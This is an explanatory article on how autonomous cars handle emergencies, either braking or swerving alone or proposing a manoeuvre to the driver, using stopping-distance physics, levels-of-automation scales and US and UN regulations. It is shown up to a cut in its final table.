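# Emergency braking and swerving in autonomous cars: acting alone or proposing a manoeuvre to the driver

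## Two ways to divide an emergency between car and driver

Crash avoidance systems detect a likely collision and help the car avoid it or hit at a lower speed. Some only sound an alarm, while others brake or steer by themselves. There are two main designs for a car that can work out what to do in an emergency. Under full automation, the car detects the danger, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out without waiting for the driver. Under intermediate automation, the car also detects the danger but only proposes a manoeuvre, which the driver must carry out. Few cars on the road propose a choice between braking and swerving, so most of the evidence on intermediate automation comes from driving simulators and from cars that only warn.

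### A child steps out

A car is travelling at 50 km/h past two parked cars when a child walks out from in front of them, straight across the road. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR (the US government's online rulebook), includes a test of this scene with a child-sized mannequin moving at 5 km/h. The car must avoid hitting the mannequin at any test speed from 10 to 50 km/h, without anyone touching the brake pedal.

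With the parked cars as close to the lane as the test allows, the child comes into view about 1.6 seconds before reaching the middle of the car's path. The car covers almost 14 metres each second, so it is then some 22 metres away. Suppose that in both designs the sensors and software need 0.3 seconds to recognise the child and predict the crossing. (That figure is only an assumption for the example.)

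The fully automated car starts braking with 1.3 seconds and 18 metres left before a collision. Hard braking on a dry road stops it with a few metres to spare.

In the car with intermediate automation, an arrow or a voice tells the driver to brake at that same moment. The driver has to notice the signal, understand what it proposes and move a foot to the pedal. If this takes one second, the driver reaches the pedal when the car is about 4 metres from the child, too late to lose much speed. The one second comes from the standard's tests behind another vehicle, in which testers brake 1.0 second after the warning. Real drivers' reaction times vary a good deal around that figure.

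The intermediate design looks much better without the parked cars. The standard also includes a test in which an adult mannequin starts in plain view, 4 metres to the side, and needs about 2.9 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path. On the same assumptions, the driver's foot reaches the pedal with 1.6 seconds and 22 metres left, which is enough to stop if the driver presses hard. The driver's extra second therefore hardly matters in this test, although it decides the outcome in the one with parked cars.

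If the next lane is free, the fully automated car might swerve into it. The car that proposes manoeuvres would have to suggest the swerve to the driver, who would then have the added task of understanding that the signal meant "left" rather than "brake".

### Time to collision

The countdown in these examples is the time to collision: the seconds left before impact if speeds and paths stay as they are. For a car approaching another vehicle in its lane,

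time to collision = distance ÷ (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead).

The eCFR text uses this formula to set the starting points of its tests, at 5.0 seconds for most tests with a vehicle ahead and 4.0 seconds for pedestrians. A car at 80 km/h closes on one ahead at 20 km/h at 16.7 metres per second, so five seconds corresponds to 83 metres. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle has no speed along the road, so the closing speed is the car's own speed, and four seconds at 50 km/h corresponds to 56 metres.

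Two cars that follow each other at 80 km/h have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite, however small the gap, until the one in front brakes. The standard therefore has to specify the gap itself for its test with a braking lead vehicle, and this can be anything from 12 to 40 metres.

### Four stages of handling a danger

The difference between the designs is easier to pin down with a framework that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four stages:

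1. Acquiring information. Cameras and radar pick up a shape at the kerb.
2. Analysing information. Software classifies the shape as a child, predicts its path and works out the time to collision.
3. Selecting a decision. The choice is to brake, to swerve, to do both or to do nothing.
4. Carrying out the action. Something has to press the brakes or turn the wheels.

How much a machine does can vary from stage to stage. Full automation covers all four stages, while intermediate automation covers the first three and leaves the fourth to the driver. The collision advisory system on airliners divides the work in the same way, selecting a climb or a descent for the pilot to fly. But Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, pointed out that such an advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, while a car's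 warning may come only a few seconds before impact, and to someone without a pilot's training.

### The ten-level scale

Sheridan, a pioneer of research on human control of machines, developed an older and finer-grained scale with ten levels. It ranks systems by how much say the human keeps over the decision and the action. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added a level 6.5 in 1997 for emergencies in which the machine must act for safety but an unexplained action would startle the person at the controls. The scale in short form, following Inagaki, is as follows.

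| Level | What the computer does | Emergency design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all | Neither |
| 2 | Offers every option | Neither |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Neither |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Intermediate automation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Between the two |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Full automation |
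| 6.5 | Announces the action and acts at once | Full automation |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Full automation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it sees fit | Full automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Full automation |

The important difference is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the car does nothing if the driver is asleep or looking at a phone, while from level 6 upwards it carries out the manoeuvre even if the driver doesn't respond. Level 5 is of little use when a crash is seconds away, because a driver who can press an "approve" button in time could probably have braked instead.

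### Where the actual systems fall

Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely but does not brake the car. Inagaki puts an alert to brake hard at level 4, which is a little too high for ordinary FCW. The US standard prescribes a rapid beep, at 6 to 12 pulses a second, and a steady red crash symbol. Neither indicates whether to brake or swerve, so the car completes the first two stages and the driver still has to do the third. Evidence from cars with FCW is therefore of limited use for understanding intermediate automation, because it shows how people react to an alarm but not whether they would follow a proposed swerve.

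Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Its exact level of automation depends on when it warns the driver relative to braking. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, recounts that the 2021 infrastructure law behind the US standard calls for systems that alert the driver and then brake "if the driver fails to do so". That is roughly level 6. The eCFR text keeps this order for a vehicle ahead. For pedestrians it requires a warning and braking but sets no order, so a car may brake as the alarm sounds (level 6.5) or slightly before it (level 7). When a child is 1.6 seconds away, there is no time to wait between warning and braking. AEB is fully automated but narrow in scope, since it decides whether, when and how hard to brake,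 but not whether to steer around the obstacle.

Automatic emergency steering both starts an evasive manoeuvre and steers the car through it. In an amendment to the international rules on steering equipment, the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE, 2018) defined an "Emergency Steering Function" that automatically detects a potential collision and activates the steering for a limited time. Such a system belongs at level 6 or above, and its exact level depends on what information it gives the driver and when. A car needs both this and AEB to choose between braking and swerving.

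Evasive steering assist fits the scale badly because it adds steering force only after the driver has begun to swerve. The driver detects the danger and picks the manoeuvre, so the decision is at level 1, and the car then helps carry it out, which is the fourth stage. This is close to the reverse of intermediate automation, where the car works out what to do and the driver does it. An older version of the UN steering rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, has a broad category that seems to suit it, covering systems that help with the steering while the driver stays in primary control.

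### What the step from proposing to acting changes

Inagaki described a simulation of this step. A car is on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front, and that vehicle brakes harder than the cruise control can match. At level 4 the car only tells the driver to brake. At level 6 it alerts the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver has not responded within a set time. At level 6.5 it brakes and alerts the driver at the same time. Over many randomised runs, level 4 had significantly more accidents than either of the others. The drivers were also simulated and were programmed to grow less vigilant after a spell of smooth cruising, so the result is better evidence for the reasoning than for the size of the benefit.

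The reasoning itself fits in two lines of algebra. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, took the case of a lead vehicle that brakes sharply while the driver behind has not yet reacted. Let *D* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *N* the probability that it correctly notices the driver's inaction, and *R* the probability that a warned driver starts to respond. If the two kinds of computer error are independent, then

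probability that a warning prevents the accident = *D* × *N* × *R*

probability that automatic braking prevents it = *D* × *N*.

Automatic braking prevents more of these accidents than the warning does whenever *R* is below 1. With made-up values of 0.95 for *D*, 0.99 for *N* and 0.7 for *R*, automatic braking prevents 94% of them and the warning prevents 66%.

The model's main weakness here is that it leaves out time. It assumes that a driver either responds or does not, and that a correct intervention always works. In practice *R* depends heavily on the time left. If *R* counts only responses that come soon enough to help, it would be close to zero for the child behind the parked cars and might be high for the adult in plain view. The formulas also cover only the cases where the danger is real. Inagaki and Sheridan found that, with the same sensors, both kinds of support misfire equally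 often when the road is safe, but unneeded braking can get the car hit from behind, while an unneeded beep mostly reduces the driver's trust. Waiting longer before judging would reduce such errors, but the delay would make warnings less effective to a greater degree than braking, because the driver still has to react after a warning.

### Who drives, and who acts in an emergency

People often confuse these two questions, partly because the best-known scale of car automation covers only the first. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE, an international association of engineers, defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 a system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions,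 but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it needs no human backup under its set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

SAE leaves AEB and collision warnings out of its levels of automation because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. A Level 0 car, in which a human does all the ordinary driving, can therefore still have fully automated emergency braking. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026) reports that AEB is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States. It also proposes moving the main deadline for meeting the new standard from 2029 to 2031. Carmakers made AEB standard largely through a voluntary pledge. In December, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the American road-safety institute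 IIHS, reported that they had met the pledge's last target, for heavier pickups and vans.

The opposite combination also exists. A car with Level 2 automation, which the driver supervises, may steer and brake through an hour of motorway traffic, but the driver still has to catch what it misses. The UN rules for such systems, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, state that they "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". Many of these cars also have AEB, so the same car can leave an emergency swerve to the driver but make an emergency stop by itself.

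Level 3 is the most awkward case. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. According to iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a preview of the international edition of the SAE text, the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A takeover request therefore suits a failing radar sensor or a crash scene that blocks the road ahead, but not a child 1.6 seconds away, so SAE counts crash avoidance as part of the system's task from Level 3 upwards.

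On the ten-level scale, a takeover request alone ranks below intermediate automation as help in an emergency, because it proposes no manoeuvre. The handover itself can be more or less automatic. In Inagaki's example of a car that returns the steering to an inattentive driver, an offer that the driver may ignore is level 5, and a few seconds' notice is level 6. Switching off the automatic steering without telling the driver is level 8 or higher, and the driver may notice only when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

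At Levels 4 and 5, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. A driverless car has no human on board who is expected to intervene, so it cannot use intermediate automation and may not have the controls that such automation depends on. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automated driving.

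## How delay changes the chance of stopping or swerving in time

A car keeps its full speed until its brakes or steering take effect. Under full automation, this wait is the system delay, the time from when the danger becomes detectable to when the brakes or steering take effect. Under intermediate automation, the driver's response time adds to the car's processing time. School physics is enough to calculate the effect of each tenth of a second of delay.

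A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) will hit a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead in 1.44 seconds if it doesn't brake or swerve. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²).

### Stopping distance and impact speed

Let *v* be the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The car travels *v* × *t* before it starts to slow down. Braking to a standstill then takes *v* ÷ *a* seconds at an average speed of *v* ÷ 2, so

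stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*).

In the example, the second term is 12.1 metres. That leaves 7.9 metres for the delay, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. If the delay is any longer, the car hits the obstacle.

The impact speed depends on how much room remains for braking. Each metre of braking lowers the square of the speed by 2 × *a*. For an obstacle at distance *d*, a car that brakes too late to stop therefore has

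impact speed = √(*v*² − 2 × *a* × (*d* − *v* × *t*)).

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | Stops after 16.2 m |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | Hits at 9 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 9.7 m | Hits at 19 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Hits at 35 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 16.7 m | Hits at 43 km/h |
| 1.5 s | All 20 m | Hits at 50 km/h, before braking starts |

These delays are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any car or driver.

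The first tenth of a second beyond the limit raises the impact speed the most. A delay of 0.67 seconds instead of 0.57 turns a stop into an impact at 17 km/h, while going from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds adds only about 4 km/h. This is because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, so it loses a large part of its speed in the last few metres of a stop.

### What the impact speed means for a pedestrian

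If the obstacle is a pedestrian, these delays make a large difference to the risk of injury. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates that risk from 202 American crashes. At 35 km/h, the impact speed after a delay of 1.0 second, a pedestrian has an even chance of at least a moderate injury. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives a broken bone or a concussion as examples of a moderate injury, and a bone protruding through the skin as an example of a serious one. By Monfort and Mueller's formulas, the risk of a serious or fatal injury rises from about a quarter at 35 km/h to just over half at 50 km/h, and the risk of death rises from about 1% to about 10%.

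The risk of injury also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. IIHS reports that at 43 km/h, the average speed in the sample, the risk of serious injury is 30% from a car of median height and 62% from a median pickup, whose front end is 33 centimetres higher.

The sample is small, and the databases contain too many severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match national figures. The percentages do not apply to children under 16, whom they left out because a car's front end strikes a shorter body higher up.

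### The time needed to move sideways

Swerving follows a different formula. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *s* moves ½ × *s* × *t*² to the side in *t* seconds. To move by an offset *y*, it needs

swerve time = √(2 × *y* ÷ *s*).

The sideways distance *y* depends on the widths of the two vehicles. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the required distance between their centre lines at half their combined width plus a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide that is heading straight for the middle of a car 1.6 metres wide has to move 1.9 metres sideways. If *y* is 2 metres and the sideways acceleration is 5 m/s², the swerve takes 0.89 seconds.

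Speed does not appear in this formula. The distance the car covers during the swerve is therefore proportional to its speed, whereas the braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Above some speed, swerving must need less road. The two distances are equal when

*v* = 2 × *a* × √(2 × *y* ÷ *s*),

which comes to 14.3 metres per second, or about 51.5 km/h, for a 2 metre offset, 5 m/s² sideways and 8 m/s² of braking. The delay has no effect on this crossover as long as it is the same for both manoeuvres.

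The car in the example is travelling just below the speed at which swerving takes less distance than stopping. It needs 12.4 metres to swerve and 12.1 metres to stop, so swerving does not make up for a late response. After a delay of 1.0 second, the car has only 0.44 seconds before it hits the obstacle, and it moves about half a metre to the side in that time. Clearing the obstacle would take a sideways acceleration of 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, 3.1 m/s² would have been enough.

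Published crossover speeds vary widely because the studies make different assumptions. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues (2014), in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, put the crossover at 71.6 km/h, assuming stronger braking and a larger offset of 3.6 metres, about a full lane. In the simulations of *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020), swerving needed less distance than braking from about 29 km/h, and the crossover speed rose with harder braking. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues (2017), in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, simulated a compact car and found braking better below 30 km/h and steering better above 60 km/h. Between those speeds, the better choice depended on the offset. Swerving becomes the better choice at a lower speed if the car only has to get past the corner of an obstacle.

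### What the formulas leave out

Brakes and steering both take time to reach full strength. Esquer and colleagues modelled a short lag after the brake pedal goes down, followed by a gradual rise in deceleration to 10 m/s². The modelled car takes 13.2 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 9.6 metres if deceleration reached 10 m/s² immediately. This build-up adds as much stopping distance as braking a quarter of a second later.

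For steering, Ackermann and colleagues allow for a loss of 0.1 seconds, but their formula for the crossover speed leaves it out. Including it raises the crossover from 72 to about 79 km/h, so a change of a tenth of a second in either direction moves the result by several kilometres per hour. In *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023) compared simple and detailed models of a swerving car. They found that the simplest kind, which treats the car as a single point as the formula here does, gives the wrong time to intervene under some conditions.

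At low speed, the swerve formula overestimates a car's ability to swerve for another reason. Even with its front wheels turned as far as they go, a slow car may not reach 5 m/s² sideways. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) reached this limit with a real electric car at around 7 metres per second (25 km/h). In their hardest tests, the planning software made the car speed up because the steering could not move it aside safely at its existing speed.

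Braking and turning also share the same grip. As a rough rule, the squares of the braking and turning accelerations cannot add up to more than the square of the maximum acceleration the tyres can deliver. If that maximum is 8 m/s², a car swerving at 5 m/s² can brake at up to 6.2 m/s². A driver who brakes as hard as possible has almost no grip left for swerving.

With less grip, the car needs to start braking earlier. Its maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road, times gravity (9.8 m/s²). *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry roads, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet roads and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. At 0.7, the car in the example can stop in time only if the delay is no more than 0.43 seconds, instead of 0.57. At 0.25, it hits the obstacle at 35 km/h even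 with no delay, the same speed as after a one-second delay on a dry road.

Slippery roads favour swerving relative to braking. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens the swerve by only 41%, so the speed above which swerving takes less distance than braking falls to about 36 km/h. This assumes that the car doesn't skid, which is harder to ensure on snow. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a truck blocking a junction one second away and found that the collision was unavoidable at every speed tested when the friction coefficient was below 0.3.

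On a dry road, the steering manoeuvres in these simulations avoided 81% of the collisions and braking alone avoided 45%. This gap is probably too wide, because the simulated emergency braking prevented no collisions above about 56 km/h, although by the paper's own formula a car at 60 km/h can stop if it has 0.85 seconds. The percentages also depend on the mix of speeds and times that Arab and colleagues chose, so they are not estimates for real traffic.

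Finally, a swerve requires free space to the side. The formula covers only the time until the car is clear of the obstacle, and at that point the car in the example is still moving sideways at 4.5 metres per second. Stopping that sideways movement at the same 5 m/s² takes another 0.89 seconds and 2 metres. The car ends up 4 metres to the side, more than the width of a typical lane. If a cyclist, a kerb or an oncoming car is in that space, the swerve may cause a worse crash than the one it avoids.

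The obstacle may also be moving. Esquer and colleagues simulated a pedestrian running across the road at 8 km/h, on course for the middle of the car's front. Swerving, always to the left, did not avoid the collision at any car speed, while full braking could avoid it at up to 40 km/h.

### The last moments to brake and to steer

Each manoeuvre has a deadline. The last moment to brake is the time to collision at which full braking only just prevents the crash. The remaining distance is then *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*), and dividing it by the speed gives *v* ÷ (2 × *a*). The last moment to steer is the same deadline for swerving, √(2 × *y* ÷ *s*). If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, *v* stands for the closing speed. With the values from the example:

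| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 7.5 m | 0.52 s before impact | 0.89 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 12.4 m | 0.87 s | 0.89 s |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 19.9 m | 1.39 s | 0.89 s |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 24.8 m | 1.74 s | 0.89 s |

The brakes or steering have to take effect by these times, so the decision must come earlier by whatever delay follows it.

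At 30 km/h, a car can still brake in time after it is too late to swerve. A fully automated car can therefore leave the driver free to act until the last moment to brake, then stop by itself. At 100 km/h, swerving is the only way to avoid the crash for 0.85 seconds after it becomes too late to brake.

A fully automated car has to decide at the start of that gap whether to rely on a swerve. In Ackermann and colleagues' system, at the last moment to brake, the car predicts whether the next lane will still be free at the last moment to steer. It waits and then swerves if the lane will be free, and otherwise brakes at once. They simulated a car at 100 km/h closing on one at 25 km/h, and assumed weaker braking of 5 m/s² to make the gap easier to see. When a car was coming up in the left lane at 120 km/h, the system waited 1.2 seconds and swerved. When that car was doing 150 km/h, the system braked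 immediately, even though the lane was still clear at that instant. The prediction assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them moves into the free space during the wait, it is too late to avoid the crash by braking.

The gap between the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve also makes AEB hard to time. An attentive driver at 100 km/h may plan to change lanes around a slow vehicle, and can still do so when it is too late to avoid it by braking. Kovaceva and colleagues note that drivers may find an intervention a nuisance if they could still have avoided the collision comfortably. But if AEB waits until the driver can no longer swerve, it starts braking only 0.89 seconds before impact, and the car hits a stationary obstacle at about 70 km/h.

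NHTSA's US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires cars to avoid contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h, so they cannot wait that long. Auto Innovators, the American carmakers' lobby group, objects that at higher speeds cars will brake far earlier than drivers expect. The group has an interest in looser rules, but the arithmetic supports its point about timing.

Under intermediate automation, the deadlines for braking and swerving are the same, but the car must signal the driver earlier to allow for their response time. In UN discussions on braking rules, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, Germany wanted cars to warn the driver no later than the last point to steer, arguing that the driver can still avoid the obstacle by steering until then. That is true only if the driver has already begun to react. A driver who needs one second to respond must get the signal one second before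 that point.

For such a driver at 100 km/h, a proposal to brake has to come at least 2.7 seconds before impact and a proposal to swerve at least 1.9 seconds before. The car can use the extra 0.8 seconds to make sure that the danger is real only if it accepts that braking may not prevent the crash if the driver fails to swerve. When it proposes a swerve 1.9 seconds before impact, the last moment to brake in time arrives less than 0.2 seconds later, before the driver can respond. If the driver then does nothing, automatic braking can only make the crash less severe. To find out in time whether the driver will swerve, the car would have to propose the swerve 2.7 seconds before impact, as early as it would have to propose braking.

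## How a car brakes or swerves on its own

Before it is too late to brake or steer, a fully automated car has to detect an object, recognise it, predict where it will go and conclude that a crash is likely. It then sends a command to its brakes or steering.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the road many times a second. One measurement is weak evidence, because a shadow can look like a person in a single picture. Software therefore links successive measurements of the same object into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and direction. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software needs five more after the first to confirm a track, this takes 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

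The software then predicts where each tracked object will go. The simplest method assumes that the object will keep its present speed and direction. This works well for a lorry on a motorway but badly for a child standing at the kerb, because the method assumes the child will stay there. The car may not predict a collision until the child starts to move.

If the predicted paths of the car and the object meet, the car calculates the time to collision and brakes once that time falls below a threshold. A higher threshold makes the car brake earlier and prevents more crashes. But it also makes the car act on more wrong predictions, and these false activations can also be dangerous.

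The brakes and steering then need time to respond. In the models described earlier, this delay is equivalent to about a quarter of a second for the brakes and 0.1 seconds for the steering.

Carmakers rarely publish how long each of the earlier steps takes, but test requirements limit the total. In the US test with a child behind parked cars, the car has about 22 metres in which to react and stop. The car modelled by Esquer and colleagues needs 13.2 metres to stop, which leaves about 9 metres, or 0.65 seconds, to detect the child, predict the crossing and decide to brake.

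### Warning, partial braking and full braking

AEB usually works in stages. According to UNECE's introduction to R152, the UN regulation on emergency braking for cars and vans, the system must detect a possible collision, warn the driver and then brake. For heavy vehicles, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* defines a warning phase that leads directly into an emergency braking phase, which starts when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

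A proposed amendment to the rules for cars, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would set the deceleration for emergency braking at 5 m/s² and require the car to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds beforehand. If the danger appears too late for that, the car could give the warning as it starts to brake.

The child behind the parked cars falls under this exception. At 50 km/h, full braking has to start at least 0.87 seconds before impact, so a warning 0.8 seconds earlier would have to come 1.67 seconds before impact, when the child is not yet visible. Even with the full 0.8 seconds of warning, a driver who takes one second to respond will reach the pedal after the car has begun braking.

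Many systems brake partially between the warning and full braking. Partial braking can itself serve as a warning, and the UN text for heavy vehicles on EUR-Lex accepts a sharp deceleration as a way to alert an inattentive driver. It also shortens the stopping distance by slowing the car while the system confirms the danger. Suppose a car at 50 km/h waits half a second before braking fully at 8 m/s². It needs 19 metres to stop if it coasts during that time and 15.3 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the danger isn't real, the half-second of partial braking has slowed the car by only about 7 km/h.

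### Planning all the time or only at the last moment

The EUR-Lex text allows AEB to act only where braking will avoid a crash or make it less severe, so the system cannot slow the car merely because a row of parked cars might hide a child.

A driverless car can brake or swerve on its own because it is constantly planning its speed and path. In the scheme that Lowe and Guvenç describe, the car merges its sensor data into a "world model", a continuously updated picture of its surroundings. Planning software uses this model to choose a manoeuvre and draw a rough path, which it then smooths. A controller follows the smoothed path using the steering, throttle and brakes. Most obstacles need only a small change to the path, well within what the car can do.

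Small changes made early can help more than fast reactions. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the brakes must take effect within 0.57 seconds at 50 km/h, but within 1.1 seconds at 40 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h beforehand therefore almost doubles the time available.

A driverless car that plans continuously still needs emergency manoeuvres, because it can meet something it failed to predict. Lowe and Guvenç argue that the car should have a separate subsystem for such cases. At high speed or on a slippery road, the car has to decide faster and use more of the available grip than in ordinary driving.

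### How automatic steering chooses a path

An emergency braking system can assume that the car will stay roughly on its present path. A system that swerves has to find a new one. A detailed design comes from van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, a collaboration between Dutch researchers and Renault. It goes through the following steps:

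1. The car estimates how sharply it can turn at its present speed, given the grip of the tyres and the state of the brakes.
2. It draws the sharpest evasive path that these limits allow. The path first leads away from the obstacle and then turns back until the car is parallel to the road. The car scales this path down to produce a set of gentler ones that fit into the free space.
3. It rejects every path that leaves the driveable area or would lead to a collision with another road user.
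4. It gives each remaining path a cost, based on how violent the manoeuvre is and how close it comes to other objects, and picks the cheapest.

The collision check in step 3 has to be quick, because the car repeats it for many paths and many moments along each path. The car first draws a circle around each vehicle. If the circles do not overlap, there is no collision. If they do, the car tries smaller circles that fit inside the vehicles' outlines, and if these also overlap, a collision is certain. The car needs a slower calculation with the exact shapes only when the outer circles overlap and the inner ones do not.

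The car then waits until the swerve is nearly its last chance. Van der Ploeg and colleagues define a "time to evade", which is roughly how long the chosen swerve needs to get clear of the obstacle. The warning starts when

time to collision ≤ time to evade + margin + warning time,

and the swerve starts when the time to collision has fallen to

time to evade ≤ time to collision ≤ time to evade + margin.

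In a made-up example, the car needs 0.9 seconds to evade, with a margin of 0.1 seconds and a warning time of 0.8 seconds. It therefore warns the driver 1.8 seconds before impact and starts to swerve 1.0 second before impact. If the danger passes after the warning, the system goes back to monitoring. If the chosen path becomes blocked during the swerve, the car looks for another, and it aborts the manoeuvre if there is none.

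The design also limits how hard the car may turn, so that the driver can overpower the steering if the system fails. The car may therefore have to rule out a swerve that its tyres could handle. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not publish the limits for their test car.

In a simulation, a car was travelling at 72 km/h when a pedestrian crossed its path at walking pace. The system could start swerving as late as 0.42 seconds before impact and still pass the pedestrian on the right. Even very hard braking, at 11 m/s², would have had to start 0.91 seconds before impact. The swerve presumably needed little sideways movement, since a car accelerating sideways at 8 m/s² moves only 0.7 metres in 0.42 seconds. The design assumes that the car has good measurements of the free space and good predictions of how others will move, which are the hard parts of the problem in traffic.

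### The tests at 65 km/h

Van der Ploeg and colleagues also tested the last part of the chain, control of the car, in a Renault Espace on a test track. The car had to move over one lane at 65 km/h, as if an object had appeared in front of it. They compared turning the car with the steering, with the brakes, and with both. To turn with the brakes alone, the car braked its left wheels harder than its right, which pulled it to the left.

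| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Steering only | Moved sideways much later than with the brakes, and overshot by a whole lane |
| Braking individual wheels | Moved sideways sooner |
| Both | Moved sideways slightly sooner still |

The steering was slow partly because its mechanism took time to respond to commands. The brakes could start turning the car sooner, and worked even if the driver was gripping the wheel. In the combined test, the car slowed at about 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, so it would have hit anything in its way at a lower speed.

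These were three runs in one prototype, and van der Ploeg and colleagues attribute the overshoot to limited tuning of the controller. Some wheels tended to lock because the prototype's anti-lock brakes worked poorly. In the combined test, the uneven braking turned the steering wheel the wrong way for the first part of the swerve. The results show that braking individual wheels can help a car swerve, but they are poor evidence of how fast a finished steering system would be.

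### Why few cars swerve by themselves

To brake, a car has to detect what is in front of it, but to swerve it also has to detect what is beside it, what is coming up from behind and where the road ends. An error during a swerve can send it into an oncoming vehicle. Swerving also has little benefit at town speeds, where a car can stop in about the same distance as it needs to swerve, or less.

The law also restricts swerving. The 2018 UN amendment on emergency steering, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2017), requires an audit of how the manufacturer made the system safe, including how it interacts with the car's other systems. The UN steering rules do not allow an emergency swerve to take the car off the road or across a lane marking. On a side with no marking, the car may move at most 0.75 metres. If the driver was already changing lanes or drifting out of the lane, the system may steer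 the car back into its original lane.

This leaves a car 1.8 metres wide about 0.7 metres on either side when it is in the middle of a 3.25-metre lane. The swerve around another car in the earlier example needed 1.9 metres. A system that obeys the UN rules can therefore move away from a cyclist near the edge of the lane, but it cannot steer around a car that has stopped in the middle. The full lane change in the Renault tests would break the rule wherever the lanes have markings.

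Cars on sale reflect these difficulties. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the first commercial systems appeared in 2017 on the Mercedes E-Class and BMW 7 Series, but these were evasive steering assist systems, which means the driver had to start the swerve. They also list the 2019 Ford Edge, the 2020 Ford Explorer and some Toyota and Lexus models, but do not say which of these begin a swerve unaided. Their list covers nothing newer, so it is only a rough guide to the cars of 2026.

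Some cars do steer by themselves for the simpler purpose of returning to their lane. *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2024), from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, defines "Emergency Lane Keeping" as an automatic correction when a car is about to drift out of its lane or into oncoming or overtaking traffic. The definition does not cover steering around an obstacle.

### How well cars brake at different speeds

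Automatic emergency braking (AEB) became common in the United States before the law set a performance standard for it. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles. According to IIHS, which brokered the pledge with NHTSA, the deadline was 2023 for lighter vehicles and 2026 for heavier ones. The heavier class had no separate target, so a carmaker could leave AEB off more than 5% of those vehicles as long as its whole range reached 95%.

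The pledge demanded little of the brakes. A system passed if it cut the speed by 16 km/h in one of two tests, run at 20 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both. A car could therefore hit the target at 24 km/h and still count. Later tests demand much longer stops:

| Requirement | Highest test speed | Braking distance at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | 40 km/h | 7.7 m |
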